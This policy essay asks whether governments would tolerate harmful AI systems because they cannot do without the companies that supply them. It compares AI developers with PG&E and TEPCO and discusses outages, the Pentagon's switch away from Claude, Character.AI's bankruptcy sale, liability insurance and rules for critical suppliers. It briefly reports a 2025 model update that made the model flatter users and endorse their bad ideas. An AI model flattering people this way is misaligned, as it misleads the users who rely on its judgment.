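Four features protected PG&E and TEPCO: nobody else could take over the power supply at short notice, repairs needed people who knew the equipment, victims expected payment out of the company's future income, and lenders' losses threatened to spread to other borrowers. An AI company with all four would be just as hard to close, and a government might put up with a harmful system because it could not do without the company. At the end of 2026, the threat to other borrowers is the only feature that the large AI companies clearly have. Victims would probably come to depend on a company's future income after a big enough accident, and how far the first two features apply depends on the customer.

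Most organisations rent their AI. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains a program, called a model, on huge amounts of text and other data, and runs it in data centres that often belong to a cloud company. Customers send requests over the internet and pay for the answers. The developer normally keeps the weights, the files that hold what the model has learned. A hospital that uses such a model often relies on both the developer and a cloud company, neither of which has a utility's legal duty to serve it.

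### Reliance on a few suppliers

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and found that three-quarters already used AI. The top three model suppliers made up 44 percent of the model suppliers that firms named, and the top three cloud suppliers made up 73 percent of the cloud suppliers named. These shares show that supply is concentrated, but what a bank would lose if a supplier stopped depends on whether it uses the model to approve payments or to draft emails.

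Failures of ordinary software are more informative. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business in Virginia disrupted British banks and the UK tax authority for several hours. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals it examined. Neither failure involved AI, but many essential services reach AI models through the same few cloud providers.

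A utility can use AI without depending on it. In late 2024 PG&E began installing a generative AI tool at Diablo Canyon, its nuclear plant, to search technical documents. The tool does not run the reactors, and the staff could presumably go back to searching without it.

AI services also fail often. Ookla, which measures internet services, counted the days on which user complaints about a service exceeded ten times their usual level. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot together had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Some of the increase probably reflects growth in users. Ookla calculated each service's usual level of complaints from the whole period, so a service that gained many users late in the period would exceed ten times that level more easily.

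### Whether customers can switch in time

The best test so far was a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved for classified networks, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). Anthropic wanted to restrict uses connected with mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

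Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February 2026 and gave it six months to hand over its work to another provider. Predictions of how hard this would be varied widely. An official had told Axios, in *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), that rival models were "just behind" for specialised government work. A source close to Palantir, whose military software used Anthropic's Claude, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping models was simple. Pentagon users warned in March that replacing Claude could take 18 months.

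The Pentagon took a little over seven months to stop using Claude. By 10 September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting of Anthropic that month (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The Pentagon finished more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026).

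Seven months is short compared with San Francisco's seven-year argument over the price of its grid. But the Pentagon could keep using Claude while it prepared the replacements, because nobody had found the model dangerous. If a model were making harmful decisions, the customer would have to choose between stopping immediately without a replacement and accepting several more months of harm.

Customers who had prepared were in a much better position. Lockheed Martin told Fortune (2026) that it expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single supplier of language models for any of its work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute.

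Ookla's figures give a rough idea of what a backup is worth. Suppose a clinic had used Claude in the first quarter of 2026, with ChatGPT ready to take over. Claude had 39 days of heavy disruption out of 90, and ChatGPT had 2. If the two services failed independently, the expected number of days on which both were disrupted would be:

39/90 × 2/90 × 90 ≈ 0.9 days

The backup would have cut 39 bad days to about one. The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that the services fail independently. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok failed at about the same time. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that ChatGPT alone drew more than 35,000 complaints in the United States. The providers identified no common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* says this leaves open whether the failures were a coincidence or came from something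 the services share.

The ability to switch suppliers protects a customer from a bad supplier, but it can also weaken safety by letting the customer leave a supplier whose limits it dislikes. Whatever the merits of Anthropic's terms, a developer that insists on restrictions now knows that a large customer can replace it within a year.

### Repairs that need the developer

An ordinary line crew can replace a worn hook on a PG&E tower. Correcting an AI model requires the weights, the training data and software, many specialised computers, and people who know how these fit together. A court can order a company to hand over files, but it cannot make the staff stay, and even they may not know why the model behaves as it does.

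An AI company may still be easier to replace than TEPCO, because a customer can often abandon a faulty model instead of repairing it, while the melted fuel at Fukushima has to be dealt with whoever owns the plant.

The exception is the work a model has already done. A bank that drops a model still has the software the model wrote, the records it changed and the loans it approved. If those contain a hidden flaw, the developer's logs and staff may be the quickest way to find it. This is an inference from how organisations use these systems, not from a known disaster. It suggests that an AI company will be hardest to do without where its model has done the most unchecked work.

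### Compensation from an AI company

PG&E and TEPCO needed rescuing because the law made them pay for the damage. People harmed by an AI system usually have to prove negligence or a defective product, and either is difficult to prove if nobody can explain what the model did. An EU directive adopted in 2024 extends liability for defective products to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but the victim still has to show a defect. A society can therefore tolerate harmful AI without rescuing anyone if it leaves the victims to bear the losses.

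If a court awarded very large damages, victims might be competing with the company's suppliers for its money. In late 2025 OpenAI had committed to spend $1.4 trillion on data centres and other infrastructure, against revenue of about $20 billion a year, according to Storyboard18. In an American bankruptcy, a company can break such contracts, and the supplier then has an unsecured claim for its loss.

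Suppose a hypothetical AI company has $100 billion of assets and no secured debt. It owes $20 billion to people its model has harmed, which it can easily afford. Then it goes bankrupt, and suppliers claim $300 billion for broken contracts. Victims get 31 cents on the dollar, or about $6 billion. Paying victims the rest would cost the government $14 billion, while saving the company by paying everyone in full would cost $220 billion. The example is deliberately harsh, because the suppliers' claims would be smaller if they could rent the computers to somebody else.

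A separate fund for victims, as Morita proposed for TEPCO, is the cheaper choice. But a government that had not prepared one would face the argument made in Japan in 2011, that only a company still in business could pay.

### Lenders and the dispute over a federal backstop

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that a government guarantee could make it cheaper to finance chips and data centres. She withdrew the remark that evening, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Lenders might want a guarantee because nobody knows how long an AI data centre will stay useful, which makes it poor security for a loan, according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025).

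OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the next day that the company did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). A day later, unnamed officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop (Bloomberg, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

OpenAI had asked for other kinds of help. In March 2025 it recommended tax credits and loans for firms building AI infrastructure, and in October it asked for a wider semiconductor tax credit, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). The letter interprets these requests in the least favourable way. Many industries receive such support, and it does not commit the government to a rescue. But public loans would make the government a creditor of the industry, and TEPCO's case shows how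 a creditor comes to depend on its debtor's success.

A year later the exposure was much larger. *No AI company is too big to fail* (Schiff, 2026) put AI investment at nearly $1 trillion for 2026 and listed banks, private credit funds, insurers and pension funds among those financing it. Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, wants Congress to promise that taxpayers will not bail out the industry. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, similarly urges policymakers to prepare to resist demands for a rescue.

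The problem with such a promise is the soft budget constraint. Schiff warns that an AI crash could destabilise the economy, and a later Congress would then be tempted to break the promise. His other proposal, that regulators reduce the risk and debt before a crisis, is more useful because it would limit the losses from a failure.

A financial crisis would also give a government reason to protect lenders, but not any particular model. The government could support the banks and let the AI company go bankrupt, just as Japan could have guaranteed other utilities' bonds and let TEPCO default. But AI developers can use their investment to influence rules before any crisis, by warning that a law will reduce their spending, as California's utilities did in 2026.

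### The case that society would tolerate harmful AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. If AI takes over that work, they need people less. A state that gets much of its revenue from AI profits has less reason to invest in its citizens, like a state that gets its revenue from oil.

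They also explain why limits on AI might not hold. A rule that keeps humans in charge of important decisions reduces what AI can produce, and the more output is lost, the more companies gain by evading the rule. Countries that accept the loss may fall behind those that don't. This can happen even if each AI system does what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues write about the loss of human influence, so applying their argument to company rescues is an inference, but it fits the Japanese case rather well. Once the state held TEPCO's shares, it had a financial reason to want the reactors running and the yearly contribution low. Something similar could happen in the United States. *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026) describes President Trump's interest in taking public stakes in AI companies. A government that owned shares in a developer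 would lose money whenever it restricted the developer's best-selling model.

Accounts of gradual disempowerment generally assume that AI progresses without interruption, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out in a critique of two of them. Interruptions so far have included outages, a military ban and a bankruptcy, but none reduced overall AI use for long.

### Rival models, falling prices and rollback

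Whether a government tolerates a harmful AI system should depend on the next-best alternative. Suppose a system saves a country $50 billion a year and causes $5 billion of harm. If the alternative is to do without AI, switching the system off costs the country $45 billion a year, and few governments would do it. If a rival system saves $48 billion and causes $1 billion of harm, replacing the first system with the rival gains the country $2 billion a year.

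In 2026 such rivals exist for most uses. Low prices also make customers more likely to keep a second model ready. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of answers at the level of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens, or pieces of words, between November 2022 and October 2024. But low prices also encourage organisations to use AI for more of their work, which makes a general outage worse.

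Developers can also return to an earlier version of a model more easily than a utility can return its grid to an earlier state. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the update made the model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. But customers can make it harder to withdraw a model. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o that August, users protested, and the company soon brought it back for paying subscribers.

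Restoring an earlier version of a program does not undo what the faulty version has already done. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but the computers that had already crashed could not simply download the correction, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. An AI agent, a system that takes actions instead of only answering questions, could similarly leave wrong payments or altered records that people would still have to correct.

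These arguments are strong against tolerating one company's harmful model, but much weaker if the harm comes from something all the models share, because every rival would then have the same problem. Competition makes it easier to replace any one AI company, but it also makes AI in general harder to give up. In the example, if the models shared the problem, the government would again have to choose between $5 billion of harm and the loss of $50 billion.

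### The sale of Character.AI

A service can outlive the company that ran it even if the service isn't essential. Character.AI let people talk to chatbots that played characters, and many of its users were minors. Early in 2026 it settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). It filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October (court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026).

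By early December the company had a buyer: Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, an investment firm's new subsidiary, which bid more than $32 million for the platform, brand and AI models. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says that the chatbots will keep running and that adult users will keep their accounts and conversations. The court was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December. If the sales close on 31 December as planned, the service will have a new owner 80 days into the case, whereas PG&E spent 17 months in Chapter 11.

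The platform was worth more running than closed, and such a sale is meant to raise money for creditors. The chatbots may therefore survive for a much more ordinary reason than PG&E did. Nobody called the service essential, and no government paid to save it. Bankruptcy law can replace an AI company's owners quickly, but the judge does not normally decide whether the product should exist.

Forty-two state attorneys general opposed the transfer of users' private conversations and said that 2.1 million of the American accounts belonged to minors. The terms of the sale exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. This restriction on the new owner came from officials enforcing consumer protection, not from the users' bargaining power.

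The sale could also show how much a model depends on the people who built it. Before the auction, Disney said it would hire most of Character.AI's staff. If it does, the buyer will have the models without most of the people who know how to correct them.

### When keeping the service keeps the harm

A court or government could replace PG&E's board, owners and safety managers and leave the wires in place. The wires were dangerous too, but people had made the decisions that caused the fires.

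Where a model makes the decisions, this separation fails. Suppose a utility lets an AI system choose which lines to switch off before a windstorm, and the system consistently underestimates the danger to one valley. If a receiver dismissed the developer's whole board, the system would still make the same choices. To stop the harm, the receiver would have to retrain, restrict or turn off the model, which would also be the most valuable part of the rescued business. If the utility no longer had engineers who could choose the lines themselves, turning the model off would leave nobody to do it.

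This problem is worse when many services use copies of the same AI model. If 1,000 hospitals each use a different AI system with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on any day, one hospital loses its system each day on average, and the others can take its patients. If they all use copies of one model with the same chance of failing, and a fault affects every copy, they all lose their systems at once about every three years on average. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but only the second could overwhelm a country's health service.

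Using models from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared many models' answers to the same test questions. In one set of results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The study tested exam-style questions rather than hospital decisions, but its results suggest that a backup model protects well against an outage or a bankruptcy and less well against bad judgment.

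### Pooled insurance

American nuclear power has the best-known system for insuring a disaster too large for any one company to cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost into three layers. Ordinary insurers pay the first $500 million or so, the nuclear industry pays about $13 billion more, and the government backstops the rest. The paper proposes a similar system for AI catastrophes, with public support conditional on meeting security and transparency requirements.

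Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes making the developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophes and for events that could easily have become catastrophes. Liability would be capped and fall only on the developer. Developers would have to insure against it, which is meant to overcome the judgment-proof problem, where a company can't pay for all the harm it causes. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter regulation.

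The obvious difficulty is that the cover may be far too small. Japan required nuclear insurance too, and its ¥120 billion came to less than 1 percent of the compensation TEPCO now expects to pay. At ¥150 to the dollar, even the American arrangement would have covered only about a seventh of that compensation before the government had to step in. European limits are lower still. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists layers of cover under the Paris Convention, an international treaty on nuclear liability, that add up to at least €1.5 billion.

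An AI pool would also have few members. The American nuclear industry spreads its $13 billion over about 95 reactors, or roughly $140 million each. Five AI developers splitting the same sum would owe $2.6 billion each, possibly after the accident had frightened their investors and customers. If their models shared the flaw that caused the accident, several of them might have to pay for their own disasters at the same time.

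Supporters point out that nuclear insurance has been profitable for decades, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats it as a successful case of pricing a rare, severe risk. The paper also notes that policy limits protect insurers from the worst losses. No American reactor has caused an accident on the scale of Fukushima, so the profits are weak evidence that insurers priced the risk correctly. There is less evidence about AI risk. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear power the closest parallel among the industries it examines, but accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear. Insurers and developers could also disagree about what counts as an AI incident.

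Exclusive liability suits a nuclear plant better than an AI model. A nuclear operator controls nearly everything that happens at its plant, whereas a hospital using a model decides which patients it assesses, who checks the results and what happens when it fails. If the developer alone were liable, the hospital would have less reason to keep a working backup.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a way to deter disasters too large for anyone to insure. Courts would add punitive damages when a system causes a smaller accident of a kind that could have been far worse. Suppose a system has a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $100 million. It also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a minor accident that reveals the same danger. For the developer to face the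 full expected loss, the minor accident would have to cost it an extra $10 billion:

$100 million ÷ 1/100 = $10 billion

This would give the developer a reason to act before the disaster, which ordinary damages cannot do. But courts would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. A penalty of that size could also bankrupt all but the largest developers, and the government would again have to decide whether customers could manage without the company.

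### Tested fallbacks and standby operators

A fallback can be a second model, older software or people. People are the best protection against a mistake that all models share, but they become harder to keep as a fallback as AI improves. One American official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. An office that relied on such a time saving would need about 12 times as many staff hours to maintain its output without the model. It is unlikely to have them, so it should decide in advance which tasks it would continue and practise doing them without the model.

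California's SB 350 created the legal basis for a company that could take over from PG&E. An AI equivalent would need a current copy of the weights and software, access to enough computers, some of the original engineers and legal authority to start work. Character.AI's auction included a simple version, a backup bidder in case the first sale fell through. Extra copies of valuable weights create more opportunities for theft, so a standby company makes sense only for models that essential services could not quickly replace.

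A standby operator keeps the model running if its developer goes bankrupt. If the model itself is harmful, the customer needs a different way of doing the work, because the standby operator would be running the same model.

Bank regulation offers a related remedy. Since the 2008 financial crisis, the largest banks have had to plan for their own failure and issue debt that regulators can cancel or turn into shares, so that lenders bear losses before taxpayers do. But when Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by UBS instead of using the resolution plan they had prepared. They did write off about 16 billion francs of the bank's debt, though a Swiss court ruled in 2025 that the write-off was unlawful. For AI companies with very large debts, similar rules could at least weaken the argument that lenders must be saved, provided the law was clear before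 anyone lent the money.

### Rules for critical suppliers in the EU and UK

The EU already regulates some of these dependencies. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have tested plans for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. European regulators can also designate a supplier as critical and inspect it. In November 2025 they designated the first 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

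The fines are modest. A critical supplier that refuses to cooperate can owe up to 1 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, for no more than six months, which comes to less than two days' revenue. As a stronger last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to stop using the supplier until it deals with a risk.

Since January 2025, Britain has had similar rules for suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial sector. A bill introduced that November proposed letting regulators designate critical suppliers to other essential services, including energy and health care. Extending the rules makes sense because a hospital has less money than a bank to test a second system, and its patients have more to lose than a bank's customers.

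These rules come closer than insurance to providing what PG&E and TEPCO lacked, because they require customers and suppliers to prepare before anything goes wrong. But the power they give regulators to ban a supplier is useful only to the extent that other suppliers can take on its customers. Suppose three AI companies each serve a third of a country's banks, and every bank has a tested plan to move to one of the other two. Any one bank could move easily, but if a regulator banned one of the suppliers, a third of the banks would try to move at once, and the remaining two companies would need 50 percent more computing capacity, perhaps within days. Regulators would have to test all the banks' plans at the same time, and pay or require someone to keep that capacity free.
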